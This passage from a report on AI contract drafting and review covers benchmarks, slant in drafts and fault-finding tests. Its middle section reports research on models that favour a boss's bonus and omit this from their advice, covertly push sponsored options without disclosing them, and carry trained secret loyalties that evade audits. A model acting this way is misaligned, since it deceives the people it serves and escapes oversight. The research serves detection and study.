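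These are low scores for the best models in the world, yet Astra for Law meets 94.4% of the individual criteria and Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3%. Small chances of failure add up, so a model that meets each criterion 94.4% of the time will meet all of 27 independent criteria only about 21% of the time. Someone who samples a few clauses from such a draft will most likely find them all correct.

A model can fail a task because a memo lacks a citation, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model wrote a dangerous contract. Much of the benchmark also tests work other than contract drafting. In one sample task, the model reads a set of contracts before a takeover and reports how a change of ownership would affect them. Neither leaderboard includes a score for human lawyers, who might well fail most of the tasks under the same rule. Still, the results show that even the best models seldom produce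 a long legal document with nothing wrong in it.

Artificial Analysis also counts statements that the source documents don't support and that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. A single such statement reduces the task's score to zero. OpenAI's leading models make about 3 to 6 of them per 100 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 makes 168 per 100 tasks, although it meets 96.0% of the criteria, more than any model ranked above it. A buyer who compared tools only by the share of criteria they meet would therefore choose the one that makes these statements most often.

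Models can catch some of their own mistakes. Grupen and colleagues examined the steps each model took and found that models that checked a draft and then changed it scored 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference given that the best total was 7.1%. Those that wrote a draft and stopped scored 1.2 points lower. Better models may check more often, so the checking may not have caused all of the difference. Still, a signer can ask for a second pass against the source documents with little effort.

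### Documents that only look like contracts

All these counts treat the draft as a contract with some number of defects. In *Contractual Deepfakes*, Mik (2026), a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that this is too generous to language models, because a generated document can look like a contract in every way and still not do a contract's job.

Mik argues that people make contracts to carry out a particular deal. The document only records what they agreed, and its words get their meaning from the circumstances of that deal. In Mik's view, a language model reproduces common wording whether or not it suits the deal. For example, delivery terms that work for a hundred tonnes of coconuts don't work for an underwater cable.

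Mik therefore separates two properties that signers tend to confuse. A contract is enforceable if a court will hold the parties to it, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It is viable if it also suits the transaction and complies with applicable law. If a generated draft is too nonsensical to bind anyone, the parties have no written contract and must prove their deal some other way. A draft that is enforceable but not viable can be worse, because it binds the parties to something neither of them wanted. Judges can strike out or repair a garbled clause, but they are reluctant to rewrite a clear one just because it makes no commercial sense.

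Mik's technical argument is partly out of date. Mik writes that models produce text one word at a time, can't go back to correct it and can't consider a document as a whole, but the models in Harvey's benchmark reread their drafts, compare them with the source files and revise them. Mik also holds that a model's draft is statistically unlikely to be a usable contract without substantial changes. On the short tasks in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study, the AI tools produced usable drafts as often as experienced lawyers did. It is hard to see why the tools' drafts would be only imitations of contracts if the lawyers' equally reliable drafts were real ones.

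In Narayanan and Singh's scores, the models did best on formal drafting quality, coherence and fit with the scenario. Regulatory compliance and allocation of risk were among their weakest areas, and within compliance they had the most trouble with legal standards and jurisdiction. These results partly support Mik's argument. A document that is better written than it is legally sound is close to what Mik means by a deepfake, and Mik predicted the trouble with jurisdiction, reasoning that training text is not sorted by country. But if models could not take the particular deal into account, they should have scored lowest on fit with the scenario, which was one of their strongest areas.

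The most likely explanation is that the prompt included the scenario. Models now seem to use the facts in a prompt fairly well, and the remaining danger is that the prompt leaves facts out. A transactional lawyer quoted in Lawyers Weekly's *Why AI-drafted contracts are creating new risks for legal leaders* similarly says that AI writes very good clauses but often misses the commercial context, so professional-looking documents contain terms that expose the client to risk. This evidence supports Mik's distinction between enforceable and viable better than it supports the theory of language models behind it.

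Mik concludes that there is little point in generating a contract from scratch for simple deals, where good templates already exist, and this practical advice also still holds. A language model saves time on writing a contract but not on reading it. When a lawyer adapts a template that colleagues have used and corrected for years, a redline shows what changed, and the reader can concentrate on that. A newly generated contract has no earlier version to compare it with, so someone has to check every line, even though its polish makes careful reading feel unnecessary.

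Spellbook's data gives some support for this. IBM had the lowest average, at 0.18 issues per contract, and the highest company average was 3.30. Spellbook suspects that better templates, standard rules for negotiators and more layers of review explain the gap. It has no direct evidence for that, but the explanation is plausible. A model can also fill in a template as easily as it can write from scratch, so the choice is less stark than Mik makes it. For the software contract, the owner could start from a published services agreement, have the model adapt it to the intent list, and read the redline closely. The owner would still need to know who wrote the template, because a vendor's standard form can be free of mistakes and still lack a data-breach carve-out.

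## How a draft comes to favour someone other than the signer

The precedents a language model follows are probably the most common source of slant in its drafts. A model that follows vendors' contracts will tend to favour vendors, even when a customer asks for the draft. Slant can also come from a vague prompt, the model's guesses about its user, instructions the tool's supplier added, or training that someone tampered with.

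### Precedents written for one side

Suppliers have more reason to write contracts than their customers do. Engel (2024), in *The Negotiation Trap*, reviews research on standard terms and explains that a supplier faces much the same risks with every customer, so it benefits from drafting one contract and reusing it. Suppliers tend to draft to their own advantage, few consumers read the terms, and suppliers rarely compete on them. A small firm that buys software every few years has no form of its own. The contracts in circulation therefore probably include more suppliers' forms than customers', and a model trained on them would tend to reproduce suppliers' terms as normal. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check the proportions. LegalSifter's *AI Contract Drafting* (2025), a contract software company's blog post, makes a similar complaint about quality, that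 AI drafts recycle the faults of existing contracts.

*Is There a First-Drafter Advantage in M&A?* (Badawi and de Fontenay, 2019) reports that many law firms with a standard merger agreement keep a buyer-friendly and a seller-friendly form of it, and the drafting lawyer picks the one that suits the client. Someone who types "draft a software services agreement" into a chatbot has not chosen which side the draft should favour.

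Badawi and de Fontenay asked whether the slant of a first draft survives negotiation. Lawyers generally believe it does, and one partner at a leading American firm advised, "always grab the pen." Many economists would expect the opposite, because they think two well-informed parties will settle on the terms that create the most value between them, whatever the first draft says.

The study covers 842 mergers from 2007 to 2016 in which the target was an American public company. Such companies usually send their shareholders an account of the negotiations, in which they normally state whose lawyers wrote the first draft. Buyers and sellers drafted first almost equally often overall, but sellers wrote 90% of the first drafts in auctions and buyers wrote 79% in other sales. Comparing all buyer-drafted deals with all seller-drafted ones would therefore mostly have compared other sales with auctions,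 so Badawi and de Fontenay analysed auctions and other sales separately. In the sales without an auction, they matched each seller-drafted deal with two buyer-drafted deals of similar size, price premium, industry, governing law, type of buyer and form of payment.

Badawi and de Fontenay then compared four terms. Two are fees for abandoning the deal, one paid by the buyer and one by the seller. The third is the "go-shop" period, the time after signing when the seller may still look for a better offer. The fourth is the "material adverse change" clause, which lets the buyer abandon the deal without paying if the seller's business deteriorates badly before completion. They scored each of these clauses by how much it favored the seller. The estimates below are for sales without an auction and account for the year and the industry.

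| Term | Average | Change when the seller drafts first | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee the seller pays | 2.5% of deal value | 0.17 points lower | No |
| Fee the buyer pays | 1.9% of deal value | 0.62 points higher | Just misses |
| Go-shop period | 5.0 days (most deals have none) | 3.6 days longer | Yes |
| Adverse change score | 11.0 | 0.66 higher | Yes |

All four changes favor the drafter. Badawi and de Fontenay conclude that drafting first helps with complex terms that clients leave to their lawyers, and does little or nothing for terms with an obvious dollar value. The buyer's fee fits this conclusion less well than they suggest, because an advantage of 0.62 points would be worth about $6 million on a $1 billion deal, though the sample is too small to show whether the advantage is real. The party with more bargaining power may also get to write the first draft,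 and matching deals on size and industry can't rule that out. In auctions, where only 25 of the matched deals had a buyer's first draft, the evidence for any advantage was weak.

Their preferred explanation is that arguing over a complicated clause takes time and expertise, so a party in a hurry accepts it. This should apply even more strongly to a small firm. The merging companies had expensive lawyers on both sides and an average deal size of nearly $5 billion, while an owner without a lawyer will probably accept more of the first draft. The owner will notice if the $10,000 monthly fee changes. Slant is more likely to survive in the definition of "Data Breach", the assignment clause and the exceptions to the cap, because they have no price next to them.

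### Whose side the model takes

When a company signs a contract, the person typing the prompt is not the signer and may have different interests. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested a similar situation, in which eight models advised a fictional company on whether to fund or cut certain investments. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the forecast was $40,000 above that target, and in the other half it was $30,000 below, so cutting a $75,000 research programme would secure the bonus. Two sentences in the instructions determined whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version also told the model to be objective.

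A forecast below the target increased the recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points when the model reported to the chief executive, 3.5 points when it reported to the board and 4.3 points when it reported to the auditor. Some response to a shortfall may be sensible, so the important figure is the 3.8-point gap between the chief executive and the auditor, which was only weakly significant (p = 0.065, one-sided test). A follow-up on four of the models gives better evidence. With the model still reporting to the chief executive, the shortfall increased cuts by 12.2 points if the chief executive would get the bonus, but by only 4.2 points if another executive would.

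Five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts when their boss's bonus was at risk. So and Imas chose the eight partly to include both models that did this and models that did not, and several were small or older, so five in eight is not an estimate of how common this is among the models people use today. In one trial, the model calculated in its working notes that the cut would earn the bonus and added that the bonus should not drive the decision. It then sent advice that recommended the cut and mentioned neither point.

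The same thing could happen if a manager whose commission depends on closing a purchase this month asked a model whether the contract was ready to sign. The experiment by So and Imas did not test contracts, but its shareholders were in the same position as the manager's company would be. Changes to the prompt reduced the effect, but a general disclosure of the conflict of interest did not eliminate it.

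One possible remedy is to tell the model to act as the client's lawyer, but the effect depends on the model. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 decisions from five leading models of the time on whether a client should break a contract. In each scenario, the client had a more profitable offer and could fully compensate the other side for its loss. Lawyers call this efficient breach and have argued for more than a century about whether a contract is a promise to keep or a choice between performing and paying.

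GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. Rizner, in a summary also titled *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports that all the models correctly calculated the point at which breach became profitable, about $2,001, so errors in arithmetic don't explain the differences in their advice. An instruction to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21, while GPT-5's stayed at 100%.

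The contract's wording also affected the models' advice. A liquidated damages clause fixes in advance what a party must pay for a breach. Adding one made the models more likely to recommend breach, by 8.9 points on average, and people respond to such clauses in the same way. A customer who asks for the clause as protection might therefore make the vendor's AI adviser more likely to recommend breaching the contract and paying the damages.

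The study shows that two models can agree on all the facts and figures and still give opposite advice, so a signer shouldn't assume that a competent model is neutral. But it tested advice about breaking a contract rather than the drafting of contracts, so it doesn't show that one model's drafts favor customers more than another's. Rizner also works for Filevine, which sells legal AI. Rizner and Krzus recommend checking important advice with several models.

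### What the model assumes about its client

A model may also adjust its advice to the type of client. Carly Snell, a law student, tested this in *Artificial Incompetence?* by giving OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 30 ordinary clauses from a commercial lease. The prompts differed only in whether they described the client as an individual, a small private company, a large public company or a nonprofit organisation. She asked the model to rate each clause from 0 (accept the wording) to 100 (renegotiate it).

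A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Snell didn't rely on a single reply. OpenAI's software reports how probable each possible answer is, and Snell averaged the five most probable ones, weighted by their probabilities:

> score = (p1 × r1 + … + p5 × r5) / (p1 + … + p5)

Here r is an answer and p is its probability. For an individual client and the clause describing the premises, the model had a 78.6% chance of answering 25, an 11.2% chance of answering 50 and a 7.0% chance of answering 75. Two rarer answers brought the total probability to 97.98%. The weighted sum of the answers was 31.095, and dividing it by the total probability gives a score of about 31.7, which is fairly mild advice to renegotiate.

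Individuals got the weakest advice on average. *Artificial Incompetence?* reports these differences from the individual's score:

| Client | Average difference | Largest difference | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | +3.98 | +39.28 | −5.82 |
| Large company | +2.99 | +22.68 | −8.42 |
| Nonprofit | +3.71 | +29.43 | −5.36 |

Most differences were close to zero, and a few large ones raised the averages. Without the single clause that produced the gap of 39.28, the small company's average advantage would fall from 3.98 points to about 2.8. Snell did not test for statistical significance, arguing that the model's output changes each time the code runs. But that variation is a reason to run the code many times, which would have been affordable because the whole experiment cost $3.81. Even a simple test across the 30 clauses would have helped.

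GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old, and a bare number is not how anyone gets legal advice. Snell suggests that the model treated individuals as having less power to negotiate. If so, the advice might be realistic, but it would still hurt the people most likely to use a chatbot instead of a lawyer. The result is a reason to test current models, and too weak to establish that they shortchange individuals. (Narayanan and Singh's models also did worst on consumer contracts, but that could have other causes.)

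Newer models respond to signs of who the user is, though they don't always disadvantage the weaker party. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models recommend flights to users whose messages hinted at their occupation. On average, the models recommended an overpriced sponsored flight to well-off users 64.1% of the time and to poorer users 48.6%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was 57 percentage points. The experiment didn't cover contracts, but a small firm that mentions its recent funding round when asking for a draft could get different terms from one that mentions a tight budget.

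### Instructions from the tool's supplier

The sponsored flights in that experiment came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a tool's supplier adds to each conversation and that the user normally can't see. Wu and colleagues used it to suggest, but not require, that the model favor certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The model then had to choose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper one that was otherwise equal.

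Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In related tests, models seldom lied about the facts, but they often described the sponsored option more favourably, and many did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models that recommended the expensive flight least often, yet it failed to disclose sponsorship 98% of the time.

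A supplier could slant a contract in the same way without making a false statement. Suppose the software vendor offers its customers a free drafting assistant and uses the system prompt to instruct it to apply the vendor's standard terms wherever the customer has stated no preference. The assistant follows the owner's intent list exactly, including the carve-out for data breaches. It takes the rest from the vendor's form, including a waiver of consequential damages like the one that defeated Silverpop's customer.

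The owner can ask the assistant about the waiver, but the same instructions may influence its answer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people resist this kind of steering. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, in which they had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When readers used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. When they used a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

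Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made it less persuasive, but 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias. Those who noticed usually identified the right book. The owner of a firm signing a $240,000 contract has much more reason to be careful than someone choosing a free novel. But readers know what they like, while the owner may have no way to judge a claim that a waiver is "standard in the industry".

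This kind of slant can be easy to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that a short request from the user, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed the effect in every model. The remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. A table works for flights because it puts the prices side by side. A contract draft has no alternative beside it, so the owner would have to ask for one, such as a version of each liability clause that a customer's lawyer would write.

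A draft can favour a third party even if nobody has paid for that. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models asked to recommend products favoured established brands, and that a rival could overcome this advantage with authoritative-sounding claims, including invented clinical evidence. Contracts often name outside businesses, such as an insurer, a hosting company or an arbitration service. A model asked to fill in those names might choose the best-known business or the one with the most confident marketing, and the signer might mistake that choice for a legal requirement.

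Some would object to a supplier's conflict of interest even if every draft were fair. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies fiduciary law to AI developers. Fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, must put someone else's interests first. The paper focuses on developers' interest in keeping users engaged, and argues that a conflict of interest is a breach of loyalty whether or not it causes harm. Correcting one bad behaviour leaves the conflict in place, because the developer makes its next decision under the same pressure. This is a good argument for independent review of drafting tools, but it is less useful to a signer, who needs to know whether a particular contract is slanted. Human lawyers have conflicts too, and Badawi and de Fontenay mention that lawyers may spend time on immaterial terms.

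### Loyalties trained into a model

An investigator could ask to see a system prompt, but a preference that someone has trained into the model itself is harder to find. Researchers call this a secret loyalty if the model covertly promotes a particular party's interests and otherwise behaves normally. The known examples are models that researchers built to test detection methods.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to serve one politician's interests, but only in conversations with a certain kind of user. The trained behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations not meant to trigger it. The models behaved almost exactly as before on ordinary requests.

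The researchers then audited the models by questioning them and by starting sentences for them to complete. When they did not know whom the loyalty served, they never found it, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When they knew the beneficiary, the best method succeeded 17% of the time. Checking the training data worked much better. Another language model, asked to rate how concerning samples of the data were, identified planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it raised more false alarms as the share fell.

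A firm buying a drafting tool can question the model but can't see its training data, so it can use only the methods that failed. Unlike an auditor with no suspects, it can list the few parties that might want to slant a software contract: the vendor, the tool's owner and perhaps a business partner of either. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that such a list would help only a little.

Other researchers have had more success with access to the model's internal parameters. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours for testing detection methods. One has a secret loyalty to a country, and another promotes itself, partly through biased summaries. The self-promoting model is more relevant to contracts, because a biased summary would mislead an owner who reads nothing else, even if the draft itself were fair.

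*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 of these models behaved as described. Only seven did so in more than half of the relevant tests and clearly more often than an ordinary model. The detection method, which retrains a small part of the model, worked on all seven. A reliable hidden preference is evidently harder to install than one might expect, and a developer or regulator can sometimes find one. A customer who can reach the model only through a website can't retrain it, and so can't use this method.

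### How worried a signer should be

The evidence from these experiments comes from flight bookings, e-books, an imaginary company's budget and models that researchers tampered with. None of it shows a drafting tool slanting a real contract toward the tool's owner, a sponsor or a hidden beneficiary, and there may be no documented case of this.

The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a clause slanted this way would look like an ordinary vendor-friendly clause, and a firm that lost money over it would probably blame its own carelessness or the vendor's lawyers. Hidden instructions in a commercial drafting tool are a realistic worry, especially if the tool is free and comes from the other side of the deal, because suppliers have a motive, many models act on a mere suggestion from the supplier, and most users in the book experiment noticed nothing.

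A secret loyalty in a widely used model seems much less likely. Whoever installed it would need access to the training process or a way to plant training data, and would risk a scandal for slightly better terms in other people's contracts. Contracts also stay on file, so if the same odd clause kept turning up in one tool's drafts, lawyers on the other side of those deals would have copies to compare.

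The owner of the small firm can notice a missing carve-out without knowing which of these caused it, but the cause affects what to do next. A slant from precedents will usually disappear if the owner tells the model to draft for the customer. If the tool's supplier introduced the slant, the owner should take the contract to a different tool or a lawyer.

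## How well language models find faults in contracts

The owner of the small firm could ask a second language model what is wrong with the draft. The model would almost certainly list some problems. The list is more useful if it includes more of the contract's real faults and fewer false ones.

Researchers measure how well language models find faults in contracts by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test documents with an answer key. Lawyers often disagree about what counts as a fault, so many benchmarks use planted faults, which someone puts into a document on purpose.

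### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a tester plants ten faults in the software contract, including a deleted carve-out and a wrong clause number. A model gives twelve warnings. Six of them point to planted faults and six to wording that is fine. Recall is the share of real faults that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of a reviewer's warnings that point to real faults:

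> recall = faults found / all faults = 6 / 10 = 60%
>
> precision = correct warnings / all warnings = 6 / 12 = 50%

A false alarm takes the owner a few minutes to check, while the missing carve-out cost the firm $380,000, so it makes sense to accept a good many false alarms to catch one more fault. But an owner who has checked thirty harmless clauses may not bother with the next one.

A model that flags every clause has perfect recall, so neither number means much alone. Researchers often combine them in the F1 score:

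> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.55

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If a model gives only one warning and it is correct, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. The ordinary average is 0.55, the same as for the model with twelve warnings, but F1 is only 0.18.

Jaccard similarity measures how closely the passage a model quotes matches the passage in the answer key. If A is the set of words the model quoted and B the set of words in the key, then

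> J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of words in both passages divided by the number in either. Suppose the right answer is clause 8.2, "Clause 8.1 does not apply to liability for a Data Breach", and the model quotes clauses 8.1 and 8.2 together. Clause 8.2 has 11 different words and the two clauses together have 22, so the score is 11/22, or 0.5. The model found the right passage but quoted twice as much as it needed to.

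None of these scores weights faults by importance, so a reviewer that catches nine typos and misses the carve-out has a recall of 90%.

A benchmark also needs documents without planted faults, to distinguish a careful reviewer from one that always reports faults. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) uses four long documents, one of them a software licence, which together contain sixteen planted contradictions. Each contradiction is between two distant sections, neither of which is wrong on its own. Each document also has a copy without the contradictions, so a model that reports one there has raised a false alarm.

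### Tests of finding clauses

The older benchmarks did not test whether a model could recognise a harmful clause. *CUAD* (2021) contains 510 commercial contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses, such as liability caps and renewal terms, which a model has to find. *CUAD* describes this kind of search as the lowest level of contract review. ContractNLI, from the same year, consists mostly of non-disclosure agreements. A model has to decide whether a contract supports a given statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. *CEBench* (2024) gives the example "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination".

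A model can do well on both benchmarks and still be little help to a signer. If the cap in the software contract is one month's fees instead of twelve, a model still gets full marks for finding clause 8.1 and labeling it a liability cap. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) also point out in *COMPACT* that the two benchmarks test clauses in isolation, so neither would test for a harmful combination like the firm's renewal and exit clauses.

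*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2025) tested newer models on part of the *CUAD* collection. It used 4,128 questions about 102 contracts, covering 41 types of clause. The models were told to quote the relevant text or answer "no related clause". For about 70% of the questions, the contract had no relevant clause. A quotation counted as correct only if it included the whole labelled passage.

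The study counts 19 models, but several are the same model with different settings. Besides F1, Liu and colleagues report F2, a variant that gives recall more weight:

> F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Solving two equations with two unknowns gives the precision and recall behind the scores. The table shows the results for some of the models. Its last column shows how often a model answered "no related clause" when the contract contained a related clause.

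| Model | F1 | Precision (derived) | Recall (derived) | Wrong "no related clause" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 0.644 | 59% | 70% | 7.2% |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.641 | 60% | 69% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 45% | 62% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 38% | 71% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 0.475 | 73% | 35% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 13% | 31% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues treat it as a sign of laziness when a model answers "no related clause" even though the contract contains one. The compressed version of Qwen3 did this for nearly a third of the relevant clauses. A model can avoid this mistake and still perform poorly. Gemma 3 4B never made it, apparently because it quoted something in reply to almost every question, and it had one of the lowest F1 scores.

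False positives in this test are also more dangerous than ordinary false alarms. Suppose the owner asks whether the vendor's liability for a data breach is unlimited, and the model quotes an irrelevant sentence instead of answering that the contract has no such clause. The owner may then sign believing that the liability is unlimited. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely missed a clause, but it often quoted text when the contract had no relevant clause, and its precision was about 38%.

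The scores by clause type are more concerning for the small firm. GPT 4.1 mini reached an F1 of about 0.9 on simple points such as which state's law governs the contract, but it scored close to zero on "Uncapped Liability", the category that includes a carve-out for one type of breach, and on the notice period for stopping a renewal. Those are two of the four subjects on the owner's intent list. Some of these clauses are rare, so the scores may be based on few examples.

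Letting the model reason at length before answering did not reliably help. It lowered the F1 of Qwen3 4B from 0.411 to 0.075, and Liu and colleagues suspect that reasoning overcomplicates a simple search. They also describe most of the models as comparable to junior legal assistants, but the study did not include any for comparison.

### A benchmark of planted faults

Roy Choudhury and colleagues, whose altered definition of "Affiliate" appeared earlier, came closer to the signer's problem in November 2025. They made 7,514 altered contracts out of the *CUAD* and ContractNLI collections and planted 23,955 faults in them, about three in each. The faults are of five kinds:

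- ambiguity, such as a vague duty in place of a firm one
- omission of a needed term
- inconsistent use of defined terms
- structural flaws, such as broken cross-references
- direct contradictions between sections

Each kind of fault has two versions, one that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law, making ten categories. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the faults by following examples. In one example, a duty to maintain data security that meets "industry standards" becomes a duty to maintain whatever security the company "deems sufficient". A second Gemini model then checked each fault against the text of the relevant law or clauses and discarded the weak ones.

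The researchers tested four models on three tasks. The first was to say whether a document contained any discrepancy. The second was to say whether the problem was a conflict within the contract or with the law. The third was to quote each faulty passage, explain what was wrong with it and, for legal faults, name the law it broke.

On the yes-or-no task, Gemini 2.5 Flash looks impressive at first. It answered "yes" for 90% to 96% of the altered *CUAD* contracts, depending on the category. Its precision was only about 49%, however, and about half the documents in the test were unaltered originals. The published scores imply roughly these results for every 200 contracts:

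| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered contracts | 92 | 8 |
| 100 unaltered contracts | 95 | 5 |

Of the 187 contracts the model flagged, 92 (49%) had been altered. The model was about as likely to flag a clean contract as a faulty one, so its flags gave the user almost no information about which contracts were faulty. A program that flagged every contract would have had a recall of 100%, a precision of about 50% and an F1 of about 0.66, which is higher than any of the four models achieved on these contracts.

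Some of those 95 false alarms may have been correct. The unaltered documents are real contracts, and Spellbook found at least one issue in about 60% of such filings. A model that answered "yes" because of an error already in the original would be marked wrong. Likewise, a model could be marked right on an altered contract without noticing the planted fault. The yes-or-no task can't distinguish these cases, so saying that Gemini 2.5 Flash "found over 90% of the faults" overstates its result.

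GPT-4o mini's results are stranger, since its scores imply that it flagged around 82% of the unaltered contracts but only about half of the altered ones. Guessing would not produce such a gap. The two sets of documents probably differed in some way besides the planted faults, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

The models also did poorly on the other tasks, which required more than a "yes". When they had to classify the fault in an altered contract from the *CUAD* collection, accuracy was mostly between 50% and 55%, hardly better than guessing between the two types. When they had to quote and explain faults, adding a worked example to the prompt made them miss fewer but also raise more false alarms. Language models graded the explanations from 0 to 5, giving about 4 for clarity but mostly around 2 for completeness. An owner might therefore understand such an explanation easily without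 realising how much it left out.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score for naming the law that a fault violated, at 13.7%. A tool that can look up statutes should do better than a model answering directly. But an owner needs the right law to check a warning, and these models seldom supplied it.

It is hard to say how much of this still applies at the end of 2026. The four models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which were small or inexpensive even in 2025. The faults are also mostly separate from one another, and Roy Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that faults in real contracts can interact.

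The checking also has weaknesses. One legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, but three language-processing researchers, not lawyers, judged the individual faults. They accepted 98.58% of them and agreed with one another almost perfectly. That shows the faults were easy to recognise as changes for the worse, but a lawyer would need to judge whether a clause breaks a particular statute. The paper also gives the size of the checked sample as 13,275 faults, or 25% of the data, but that would be 55% of the 23,955 faults in total. The sample may have come from a larger pool before the weak faults were discarded. The discrepancy doesn't affect the models' scores.

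### Leading models in 2026

Researchers have since given better models harder tests. Before a contract is ready to sign, lawyers "scrub" it, reading it one last time for drafting errors. For *ContractScrub*, Bang, Fielding and colleagues (2026) had experienced lawyers prepare contracts with errors such as misused defined terms, wrong references and inconsistent language. They scored each model by its macro-average recall, which is the share of errors it found in each of nine categories, averaged across the categories so that rare kinds of error count as much as common ones.

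In the August 2026 version of *ContractScrub*, only one leading model reached 0.75. The ICML machine learning conference abstract of the same title puts only one model above 0.60. The higher figure may reflect newer models. Even the best model would miss about a quarter of the errors in an average category. A reader can identify these errors from the contract alone, without knowing the law or what the signer wants.

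The test may be harder than ordinary proofreading in that each contract has many more errors to find. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models that uses the same benchmark, reports that the benchmark has 3,014 items in 44 contracts, or about 69 per contract. The signed contracts in Spellbook's count averaged 1.2 issues. A model that stops after listing forty errors would score badly on this test but might do well on a contract with only two or three.

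A small Japanese test suggests that reviewing contracts is harder for models than drafting them. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) used government model contracts to build checklists of points that a good review or draft should cover. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, covered 97.8% of the points when drafting and 47.5% when reviewing. Smaller open models covered 17% to 24% when reviewing.

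The drafting score rests on six tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 graded its own work. Self-grading is more likely to inflate a score than lower it, so it probably doesn't explain the poor result in review. The checklist might explain it, because two competent lawyers reviewing the same clause would raise different points, and a model gets no credit for a sensible comment that isn't on the list. Still, the gap between the drafting and review scores is too wide to dismiss. It also makes sense, because a drafter can follow a familiar pattern, while a reviewer has to notice where someone else departed from it.

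Models know the patterns of commercial contracts well. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested six models by hiding a clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and having them pick the right one to fill the gap. The models were right 87% of the time overall, and the weakest was right 84% of the time. Memory can't explain much of this, because 112 of the contracts became public after at least two of the models had finished training. The results are encouraging for an owner worried about missing terms, but the models knew that there was a gap and where it was, and the owner doesn't.

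All six models failed on the same five contracts. If each had failed independently 13% of the time, there would almost never be even one contract in 119 that all six failed on. The same contracts are evidently difficult for different models, which limits how much safety a second model adds.

A reviewer also has to decide which faults to put first. *RedlineBench*, which micro1 built with Crosby, tests models on negotiating software service agreements over several rounds of markup, using lawyers' own markups as the standard. GPT-5.5 scored highest, but the scores were close, and all the models were weak at picking out the issues the lawyers considered most important. According to micro1, the models also accepted the other side's changes too readily. If the missing carve-out is comment 27 of 30, a busy owner may never get to it, even though it would count as found under the benchmark's answer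 key.

A model that finds a fault may not be the best one to fix it. Wardas (2026), in *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts*, tested models on both jobs and recommends separating the two jobs, because a model could perform much better on one than on the other. He also advises against choosing a legal tool by its rank on a general leaderboard.

### Tests that companies run themselves

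Companies that sell legal AI also publish tests, and their own products tend to do well. *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) compares 11 AI systems in 3,282 pairs of reviews. LegalOn, which ran the test and sells contract review software, came first. A language model picked the better review in each pair without being told which system had written which. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, and lawyers checked a sample of its decisions.

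Those are sensible precautions, but the systems did not work under the same conditions. The general-purpose models received the whole contract and all the guidelines at once and answered in a single pass, while LegalOn's product checked about 21 guidelines one at a time. LegalOn's product also runs on the same models as its rivals, so much of its lead could come from asking one question at a time, which anyone can do with an ordinary chatbot. The test would have been more informative if the other models had worked that way too.

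The judge's preferences are also weak evidence of how many faults each system missed. On a guideline about service agreements, the judge preferred LegalOn's review to the best general-purpose model's in 61% of the comparisons that weren't ties. That could happen whether both reviews were good or both missed the same problem.

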